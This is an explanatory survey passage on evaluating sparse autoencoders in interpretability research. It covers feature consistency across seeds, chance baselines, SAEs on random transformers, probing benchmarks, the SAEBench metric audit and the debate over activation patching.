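$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\langle a_i, a'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\|a_i\|_2\,\|a'_{\pi(i)}\|_2}$$

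Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the columns of the two decoders, and $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings. A score of 1 means the dictionaries are identical up to order, scale and sign.

In Song and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were the most consistent designs, with TopK scoring about 0.80 at 16,384 latents. This conflicts with Paulo and Belrose's finding that TopK is less stable than ReLU. The two teams used different layers, dictionary sizes and scores, but the difference in tuning may matter most. Song and colleagues chose each design's settings to maximise consistency, while Paulo and Belrose controlled for sparsity.

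Averages also hide a lot of variation between features. Among the rarest latents in the TopK SAEs, matched pairs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 among the most frequent.

To test whether consistency tracks correctness, Song and colleagues planted 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the planted features and ordinary ReLU SAEs scored 0.63, and for both, agreement between seeds ended up close to these scores. But when they gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 planted features, it scored 0.95 against the planted features and only 0.77 against other runs, which suggests that an SAE with spare latents can recover every feature and still look unstable.

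They also give a theoretical argument for why TopK SAEs should agree. It extends the spark condition to learned dictionaries, but it requires the data to include a particular set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, where $n$ is the number of latents and $k$ the number active. The small planted test would need 940,800 examples, but the experiment used only 50,000. The later version of the paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), acknowledges that nobody can verify whether real data meet this requirement.

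### What chance alone would give

A stability score is hard to read without knowing what two unrelated dictionaries would get. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$. The best match among $p$ random directions is much closer, at roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{d}}$$

when $d$ is large. For 16,384 latents in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions this is about 0.16, so 0.80 is far above chance. In the planted test with 8 dimensions the approximation breaks down, but two unrelated random dictionaries would score somewhere around 0.6. The ReLU SAEs' 0.63 may therefore mean that they recovered almost nothing.

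*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports every stability score next to the score for random dictionaries. When SAEs were trained on stored activations with limited compute, reconstruction could look converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training raised the similarity, but agreement on when latents fire and what they do lagged behind.

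In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu measured the delay in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the average similarity between each latent and its closest match in another run kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It levelled off at 0.73, which was 2.44 times the chance level of about 0.30.

More varied data helps too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on subsets of the data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was near the reference level at both sizes. Automated-interpretability scores didn't rise steadily with data and sometimes fell, so they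 would be a poor way to tell when the features had settled.

Undertraining probably isn't the whole explanation for unstable features, since Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared, defining a match as a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The average reappearance rate was about 75%, but most latents returned almost every time and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them barely hurt reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many to offset how rarely they fired.

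The unstable latents from different runs nevertheless occupied similar regions of activation space. As with the rotated Gaussian sources from earlier, the runs found roughly the same space but different axes within it. The region's effective dimension is around 60% of the whole space, so even unrelated regions of that size would overlap a good deal. But a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their direction in one SAE worked almost as well on another, which suggests that the overlap is more than chance. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right, a researcher shouldn't build an explanation on one of these latents, but might still learn something from the subspace they span.

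### When the runs agree for the wrong reason

Training runs can also agree for reasons unrelated to the model. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection. They think another team's success in matching latents between SAEs for adjacent layers of Gemma probably depended on this shared starting point. Liu describes a temporary artefact in which restarting latents that had stopped firing raised the similarity between runs to 0.888 at epoch 10, after which it fell below the level for runs without restarts.

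Changing the seed wouldn't reveal an error that the loss rewards. As the "pig" and "mammal" example showed, a sparsity penalty can favor a latent for "mammal other than pig" over one for "mammal". Every run uses the same loss, so every run may learn the same wrong latent. Song and colleagues' planted features didn't imply one another, so this kind of error was unlikely to appear in their tests. They warn in the 2026 version of their paper that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness to the model.

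### SAEs on untrained transformers

Korznikov and colleagues' frozen SAEs kept the model intact and randomised part of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues, describes the reverse experiment. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models that had learned little or nothing:

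- One version was the model as it stood at step 0, before any training.
- Another replaced every weight with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix.
- A third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the matching output weights.

As a negative control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so a repeated word got a different vector each time.

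Their main measure was an automated-interpretability score called fuzzing. A language model is given a latent's description and passages with certain tokens marked, and it predicts whether the marked tokens really activated the latent. The score is the AUROC of those predictions. Korznikov and colleagues used a similar score, but theirs had the model predict which passages activate the latent.

On Pythia-6.9B, with 100 latents sampled from each SAE, the fuzzing curves for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the negative control was close to chance. The trained and randomised models' reconstruction measures were also much closer to each other than to the control's. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results for the models that were rechecked.

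Randomised versions of the smaller models were an exception, with relatively low interpretability scores. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers quite well. Karvonen and colleagues, in earlier work on chess models, also found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A third common measure is how well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. This measure doesn't allow a fair comparison, because a random model predicts badly with or without the replacement.

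The latents also differed between trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of the tokens that activated each latent, which is low if the latent responds to a single token and higher if it responds to many. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers. In randomised models it stayed lower, and typical latents responded to one word, such as "trainers" or "papers". Such latents score well because they are easy to describe. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

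One could reply that the SAEs did nothing wrong, because a random network passes on structure from its input. Suppose the input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features, $D$ holds their directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon,$$

which has the same sparse features in new directions. An SAE that finds them has found something real about the activations. Heap and colleagues take this possibility seriously, though their toy experiments complicate it. Random two-layer networks produced outputs with nearly as much apparent sparsity from Gaussian noise as from sparse features, so some of the structure may come from the architecture.

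The reply is a reasonable defence of SAEs, but it doesn't make the score good evidence of what a model has learned. If the patch-reviewing model has a latent that fires on the word "password", a good description shows that the word reached that layer, as it would in an untrained copy. Using language models to both write and grade the descriptions is also a problem. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that agreement between several language models may reflect shared biases.

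### Fake copies of features

Tests against labels also need a control for chance, since some latents in a large SAE will match almost any label by luck. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls for this with Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that compares each variable with a fake copy of itself. Enkhbayar took the 512 latents with the highest average activation, out of 32,768 in an SAE for Pythia-70M, and tested them on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled by sentiment.

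The fake copies, called knockoffs, have to meet two conditions. Swapping any set of latents with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution unchanged, so the fakes have the same pattern of correlations as the originals. And once the original latents are known, the knockoffs must contain no further information about the label. Enkhbayar fitted a logistic regression that predicted sentiment from all 1,024 variables, and scored each latent by how much larger its coefficient was than its knockoff's:

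$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If a latent adds nothing about sentiment beyond what the other latents provide, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are luck. The method takes the smallest threshold $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le 0.1$$

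and keeps the latents at or above it. With a threshold of 0.158, this selected 129 latents, which means that no more than 11 knockoffs can have beaten their originals by that margin.

The method guarantees that false discoveries make up at most 10% of the selection on average over repeated use, so this set of 129 could contain more. Enkhbayar also treats the other 75% of the latents as noise or spurious correlation. This doesn't follow, because the regression may skip a latent when another one supplies the same information.

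The guarantee also depends on knowing how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated them with a Gaussian, but a latent is never negative, and one of the highest-scoring ones was inactive about 95% of the time. A Gaussian copy would look quite different, so the first condition fails. It's unclear how much of the guarantee still holds.

Even perfect knockoffs would only control false claims that a latent is associated with the label. People supplied the sentiment labels, and the procedure doesn't test whether Pythia uses a latent, so a latent could pass even if Pythia doesn't use it.

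Suppose an SAE for an untrained transformer has a latent that fires on "terrible". The latent would probably reappear if the SAE were retrained with a new seed, since the word always enters the network as the same vector. A language model could describe the latent accurately, and knockoffs could correctly select it as a sign of a negative review, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. Retraining an SAE can expose latents that depend on the seed, but a latent that survives may still be an artefact of the text, the architecture or the SAE's loss, which stay the same when the seed changes.

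## Labelled tasks as a test of unlabelled features

A latent can reappear when an SAE is retrained and still be an artefact, so researchers have also asked whether latents help with tasks whose answers people already know. If an SAE has found the properties a language model uses, its latents should make it easier to tell, for example, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a user wants help with a crime.

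An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so they can't contain information about a label that the activations lack, but they might make that information easier to find. Suppose the software company has only 20 labelled patches and wants a probe for "touches passwords". An activation has thousands of numbers, so with 20 examples many directions will separate the two groups by luck. If one latent already represents "touches passwords", the probe only needs to use that latent. Real features should therefore help most when labels are scarce or unreliable, or when the probe will be used on text unlike its training data.

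### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. In one dataset, the label is whether a name belongs to a basketball player; in another, it is whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the activation at the last token. For each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression on those alone. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

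With so many SAEs and settings to choose from, one of them will beat the baselines on almost any dataset by chance. The team therefore simulated having to choose a method before seeing the test data. From a set of options they called a quiver, they picked the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. They then compared the results with and without SAE probes in the quiver.

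With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average test performance. An SAE probe won validation on 14 of the 113 datasets. An extra option can hurt if it sometimes wins validation by luck. The team then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and, separately, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes won validation on up to 40 datasets in these tests but brought no average gain.

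To test noisy labels, the team flipped up to half of the training labels. This also corrupted the validation data, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again the SAE didn't help. They made the same direct comparison on eight datasets where the test text differed from the training text, and the SAE probe often did worse. One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after the team translated them into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

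Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the SAE's win rate against last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It dropped to 8.7% when they also let the baselines combine tokens, by learning which ones to attend to. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe their results as substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

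Nobody knows how much a perfect SAE would have helped, so it is unclear how much this counts against SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They suggest repeating the test on models trained to play board games, where researchers know more about what the features should be.

### Harmful requests and 500 concepts

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained probes on prompts with some jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get around a model's refusals, and tested them on different datasets with different jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 even on the new prompts. No single SAE latent was enough to fit the training data, so they used a probe on about 20 latents, which did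 well on held-out prompts of the same kind but noticeably worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAE seems partly at fault. A linear probe trained on its reconstructions instead of the activations lost only 0.002 of AUROC on familiar prompts but 0.048 on new ones, so the reconstructions had lost information the probe needed to generalise. The rest of the failure is harder to explain. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as one basic concept, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no latent for it, and the linear probe may be combining many concepts. They also came to doubt their starting assumption that a good SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They still gave SAE research a lower priority, partly because several other teams had reported negative results at about the same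 time.

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include a given concept. For each task they sampled 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE latents for two Gemma models, and had a language model write examples with and without each concept. Asking the model to mention the concept worked best for steering, followed by finetuning. For detection, one of the best methods used as its direction the average activation of examples with the concept minus that of examples without it. SAEs weren't competitive at either task.

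Taking the concepts from latents' own descriptions penalises a good latent with a bad description, even though it seems to favour the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but the language model they used to describe latents labelled it "names of researchers and scientific authors". Wu and colleagues included a version that chose the latent by its AUROC on labelled training examples, which should avoid this problem in most cases.

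### Useful for a label, or used by the model

Like Enkhbayar's knockoffs, these experiments show at most that a latent is useful for a label people chose. They don't show that the model uses the property, and either can be true without the other.

The "living room" latent failed in French, which is a defect if the task is to recognise mentions of living rooms in any language. But Gemma may well have a feature for the English phrase, and the latent may track it perfectly. A latent can also score well for reasons unrelated to the label's meaning. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with an AUROC of 0.82 that responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop.

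Sometimes the labels are wrong. Another latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but its output often differed from the labels in a standard grammar dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the vote differed from the original label for 25% of them. On those sentences the latent matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did, so scoring it against the original labels would have counted some of its correct answers as mistakes. Ordinary probes could also reveal the suspicious labels once the team looked for them.

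In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply to the negative results by arguing that SAEs are more useful for finding unknown concepts than for working with known ones. In probing and steering, the researcher names the concept first, and there are many good methods for working with a named concept. The paper's main example is a study of which headlines attract readers. The researchers trained an SAE on representations of headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions became hypotheses, and more of them held up statistically than hypotheses from methods without an SAE. A latent that misses half the headlines about protests does little harm, because a researcher who has the idea of protests can label the headlines directly and discard the latent.

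This is a good defence of SAEs as a tool for exploring data. Smith and colleagues similarly learned from a latent for question marks that only their harmless prompts contained questions, and they fixed the dataset. The fix also helped the linear probe that went on to beat the SAE. But a hypothesis about headlines can be correct whether or not the language model uses the concept, so these successes are no better evidence about the model's features than the probing failures were. Peng, Movva and colleagues also cite work on how a model plans a rhyme. That work does concern the model, and the researchers had to intervene to confirm what the latents suggested.

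### What SAEBench measures

Even if labelled tasks can't show that SAEs are worth using, they might show which SAE is better. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench for this purpose and used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. It has eight metrics. Korznikov and colleagues' tests of partly random SAEs used versions of three of them: automated interpretability, sparse probing, and RAVEL, which checks whether an edit can move Paris to Japan and leave its language French. Another, loss recovered, compares how well the model predicts text in three conditions:

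$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. A score of 1 means that the replacement leaves the loss unchanged.

The unlearning metric measures whether suppressing certain latents makes the model worse at questions about dangerous biology but not at other subjects. The absorption metric uses first-letter tasks to test for the fault in the "pig" and "mammal" example, where a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them and inexplicably fail to fire on the rest.

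Absorption may depend on the size of the SAE. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, predict that a general feature lost as an SAE grows will return once the SAE is large enough, if it also has the right sparsity. They tested this on two embedding models, using labelled hierarchies of geography, species and word prefixes. Recovery at every level of each hierarchy was best in SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents, and in some cases a general feature faded and then came back.

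The other two metrics in SAEBench remove latents and watch what happens to a probe. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned the wrong thing. It might be trained to recognise professions from biographies in which profession and gender always go together, so that it relies partly on gender. The researcher sets to zero the $N$ latents most associated with gender and tests the probe on biographies where the two are independent:

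$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Each $A$ is an accuracy, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on unbiased data. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and the clean probe reaches 90%, the score is 0.5. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several professions. It removes the latents that affect one probe most, and the score is that probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes.

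Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics, although they were slightly worse at reconstruction. Their results on the metrics are a reason to prefer them only if the metrics track quality.

### Auditing the metrics

David Chanin, who co-wrote SynthSAEBench, audited six of SAEBench's metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). One was a newer form of sparse probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets rather than the original's five. The audit left out absorption, which diagnoses one particular fault, and unlearning, which requires chat models.

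Chanin first scored the same SAE five times, changing only the metric's random seed. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average score for probing on the 113 datasets, 4.4% for SCR with 10 latents removed, and 39% for TPP at the same setting, where the scores are close to zero. If one score has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two SAEs' scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, a 95% test multiplies this by 2.78, so the difference has to exceed about $3.93s$. For SCR with 500 latents removed, $s$ is 0.022 and the average score is 0.35, so two SAEs scored once each have to differ by almost 0.09 to pass this test.

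The next test followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on. SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even with 10 removed. These falls probably don't mean that training made the SAEs worse, because Ghosh and colleagues found that latents move towards those of a well-trained reference as data increases. Training could still have done so, since reconstruction can improve while latents get worse.

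Chanin also trained four close variants of the Matryoshka design, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores differed between the variants by more than chance would explain, and four of these measured reconstruction. On SCR with 10 latents removed, a different variant scored highest for each seed.

A score could be steady and rise throughout training but still measure the wrong thing. To check this against SAEs of known quality, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's planted features, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Chanin also built a perfect SAE by hand, with the 4,096 most frequent planted directions as its decoder and their exact strengths as its latents. The labelled tasks became questions about planted features, and a simple one was whether feature 1,347 is active. People's concepts may not match single features ("the letter L" might be a capital L or a small one),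 so other tasks used logical combinations of features. Some of these, the mixed tasks, combined frequent features with features too rare for an SAE of this size to learn.

The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and the average cosine between latents and their matched planted features. A value of 1 means the metric ranks the trained SAEs in exactly the right order, and −1 means it ranks them in reverse.

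| Metric | Latents used or removed | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, mixed concepts | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.55 / 0.65 / 0.82 |
| TPP, frequent features | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.42 / 0.75 / 0.71 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

TPP has no correlation with quality at its standard setting of 10 latents. Its correlation is higher for the rare features, which these SAEs shouldn't have latents for, so it probably doesn't measure how well they learned their features. SCR looks acceptable with 10 latents removed, but the perfect SAE still scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 removed, better SAEs tend to score worse. One possible reason is that a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the spurious feature, so removing 10 also removes several that represent other features, and removing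 500 removes hundreds of them.

Sparse probing does best. It can identify a poor SAE, but it has trouble ranking good ones because their scores are close to the maximum. With 16 latents and a single frequent feature to detect, almost every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate, although their average cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin couldn't run this test on automated interpretability or RAVEL. Automated interpretability needs text for a language model to describe, and a planted feature is only a direction with a number. RAVEL needs a language model whose answers can be changed by an edit. For these two methods, the audit shows how steady the scores are and how they change during training, but not whether they track true quality.

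A separate control, on a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B, complicates the advice to drop SCR and TPP and rely on probing. Chanin shuffled the decoder, so that each latent kept its activity but contributed some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. Sparse probing scored 0.857, against 0.858 before the shuffle, and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, because neither metric uses the decoder. SCR and TPP fell to about zero, and RAVEL's score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Sparse probing, the most reliable metric in the audit, therefore can't detect when an SAE's decoder directions are all wrong, which matters to anyone who wants to steer a model with them.

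### Planted data as the judge

The audit tests metrics on planted features instead of real ones, so its results depend on how SynthSAEBench generates those features. Chanin tried three other versions of the generator, with features active half as often, 1.5 times as often, or at more variable strengths. Among the trained SAEs, SCR's correlation with quality at its standard setting ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. The correlation for sparse probing on single features was 1.00 with more frequent features and 0.00 with less frequent ones. Chanin attributes the zero to an irregular relationship between sparsity and quality in that version, and considers the swing in SCR too large to be noise. But each version had only five trained SAEs, so neither swing is strong evidence about the metrics. With five items, swapping two neighbours lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.9, and correlations between unrelated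 rankings have a standard deviation of 0.5.

The favourable result for probing is also somewhat circular. Part of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's case for SynthSAEBench was that it reproduces how SAE designs compare on probing tasks with real models. If probing scores on real models were misleading, a generator that reproduced them would be less credible, and so would the favourable result for probing that it produced.

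The result for SCR is better supported, because a metric that fails on planted features is unlikely to work on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied the same lower-bound reasoning to SAEs. Chanin says the metrics that passed could still be wrong on real models in ways nobody can measure.

### Dictionaries built from labels

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) avoid planted data by choosing a task that researchers already understand well. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues worked out in 2022 which parts of the model produce this answer and what information they represent: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

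With these three attributes labelled, one can build a dictionary without an SAE. The vector for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a(p) \mid \text{IO}(p) = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a(p)]$$

IO stands for "indirect object", and $a(p)$ is the activation for prompt $p$. An activation is approximately the overall average plus one vector for each attribute. To change Mary to Mike, one subtracts Mary's vector and adds Mike's.

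Makelov and colleagues used this dictionary as a standard for SAEs. They first tested whether the model could still do the task from the reconstructions alone and whether it failed without them. They also compared latents with the labels. In the most demanding test, they edited the activation to change a name. For comparison, they ran the model on a prompt containing the new name, inserted the activation from that run into the original run, and recorded the model's prediction. An edit succeeded if it led to the same prediction. Each edit could swap one latent for another, but the SAE didn't need a latent for "Mary". Any swap that brought the activation close to the target would do, so an SAE wasn't penalised for dividing the task up differently.

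This freedom means an SAE could allow any edit without having separated the attributes. If it had one latent for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in all, any edit could be made by swapping one latent for another. The team therefore also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced.

The 2024 preprint of the paper concluded that SAEs controlled the model less successfully than the labelled dictionary did. The final version added newer designs. Basic SAEs were still much worse than the labelled dictionary, but Gated and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with it. An SAE with its decoder frozen at random directions did significantly worse than a trained one. However, Makelov and colleagues trained the Gated and TopK SAEs on prompts from this one task, and set the TopK version to use three latents at a time, matching the number of attributes. Basic SAEs trained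 on ordinary web text did worse at editing than those trained on the task.

This method comes closer than probing to testing what the model uses. The attributes come from an analysis of how GPT-2 does the task, and the test depends on what GPT-2 predicts after the edit. But people still chose the attributes, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. They found that the choice mattered, since not every set of attributes approximates the activations well. The method also takes a lot of work for each task and is easiest to apply to behaviour that somebody has already explained. *SAGE* (2024) reduces the work by automatically finding which parts of a model process an attribute, and extends the comparison to new tasks on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B.

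## Changing the model's internals to test a claim

A latent can match a label even if the model never uses the latent. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change its activation and see what happens to the output.

The usual way to test a claim by changing a model's internals is activation patching, which Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the primary tool of mechanistic interpretability. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model on that sentence and stores the activation of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation swapped in at the same component. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably carries information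 that the model uses to pick the city.

Swapping in an activation from another prompt gives stronger evidence than correlation because the prompt and the rest of the network stay the same, so any change in the output must come from the swap. The new activation can still differ from the original in several ways at once, so researchers choose pairs of prompts that differ only in the property they are studying.

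### Patching a single direction

Replacing a whole component is crude if a feature is one direction among many. Researchers therefore also patch along a single direction $v$ of length 1:

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot x_{\text{source}} - v \cdot x_{\text{base}})\,v$$

The base is the run that the researcher changes, and the source is the run that supplies the new value. Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays the same.

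Makelov and colleagues showed that this can go wrong. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later part of the network uses it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

Take a base activation of (1, 0) and a source activation of (−1, 0). Patching along the first coordinate gives (−1, 0), and the output stays the same because nothing reads that coordinate. Patching along the second coordinate replaces 0 with 0. But patching along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives

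$$v \cdot x_{\text{source}} - v \cdot x_{\text{base}} = -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2} = -\sqrt 2,$$

$$x_{\text{patched}} = (1, 0) - \sqrt 2 \cdot \tfrac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt 2} = (0, -1).$$

The second coordinate is now −1, a value no input would produce, and the output changes. The patch used information from one direction and changed the output through another, although the network itself never connects the two.

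A third coordinate turns this into a working network. For an input $x$, the hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The signal normally travels through $h_3$. With a base input of 1 and a source input of −1, the diagonal patch gives (0, −1, 1) and an output of −2 + 1 = −1. Patching $h_3$ also gives −1, so we can't tell from the output which patch used the network's normal route. Replacing the first two coordinates together gives (−1, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, which is a useful warning sign about the diagonal patch.

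Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using a task where the model must continue a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the direction that records which name came first. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the intended effect.

The experiment applied DAS to the MLP in layer 8, a block of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Two scores measure a patch's effect. The first is the percentage by which the patch reduces the model's log-odds in favor of the correct name. At 100%, the model on average favors neither name, and above that it favors the wrong one. The second is the share of answers that flip.

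| What the patch replaces | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: entire activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: entire activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

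The MLP's 3,072 neurons feed into a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated much of its effect, and replacing the entire activation slightly helped the model. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. Every part of the residual stream affects something downstream, so for that direction Makelov and colleagues removed the part that has no effect on three important attention heads. They recommend patching the residual stream because every update to a token goes through it.

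*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations away from values the network normally produces. It also built examples in which the behaviour matched the researcher's hypothesis even though such an activation had switched on a hidden pathway.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation may have a disconnected part. They point out that even $h_3$ in the three-coordinate network has one. By their calculation, removing that part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the test would reject the direction that Makelov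 and colleagues consider correct.

The reply's calculation gets 20% because it doesn't rescale the vector after removing the disconnected part, which shortens it. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length restores the full effect. Rescaling also restores the diagonal's full effect, because the two remainders differ only in length. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect and looks better than $h_3$. So Wu and colleagues are right that this test can't pick out the real route in the toy network, with or without rescaling.

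Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. In their view, a patch that flips 4% of answers has failed to find anything. The log-odds score can be high even when nothing important has changed. For example, if the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the patch has removed about half of the preference. Makelov and colleagues had defended the score by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three patches of this size together could change the answer. A second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that this invites overfitting.

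The two teams got similar numbers for the name task. Wu and colleagues flipped about 4% of answers in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. What they disagree about is when a direction counts as part of the model's mechanism, and the toy network shows why this is hard to settle. Its activation can be split in two:

$$(x, 0, x) = \left(\tfrac{x}{2}, \tfrac{x}{2}, 0\right) + \left(\tfrac{x}{2}, -\tfrac{x}{2}, x\right)$$

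The first part lies along the diagonal and contributes $x$ to the output. The second contributes $-x + x = 0$. On this description the diagonal carries the whole signal, which is just as accurate as saying that $h_3$ carries it. Wu and colleagues see such cases as facts about how networks represent things, which a good method should discover.

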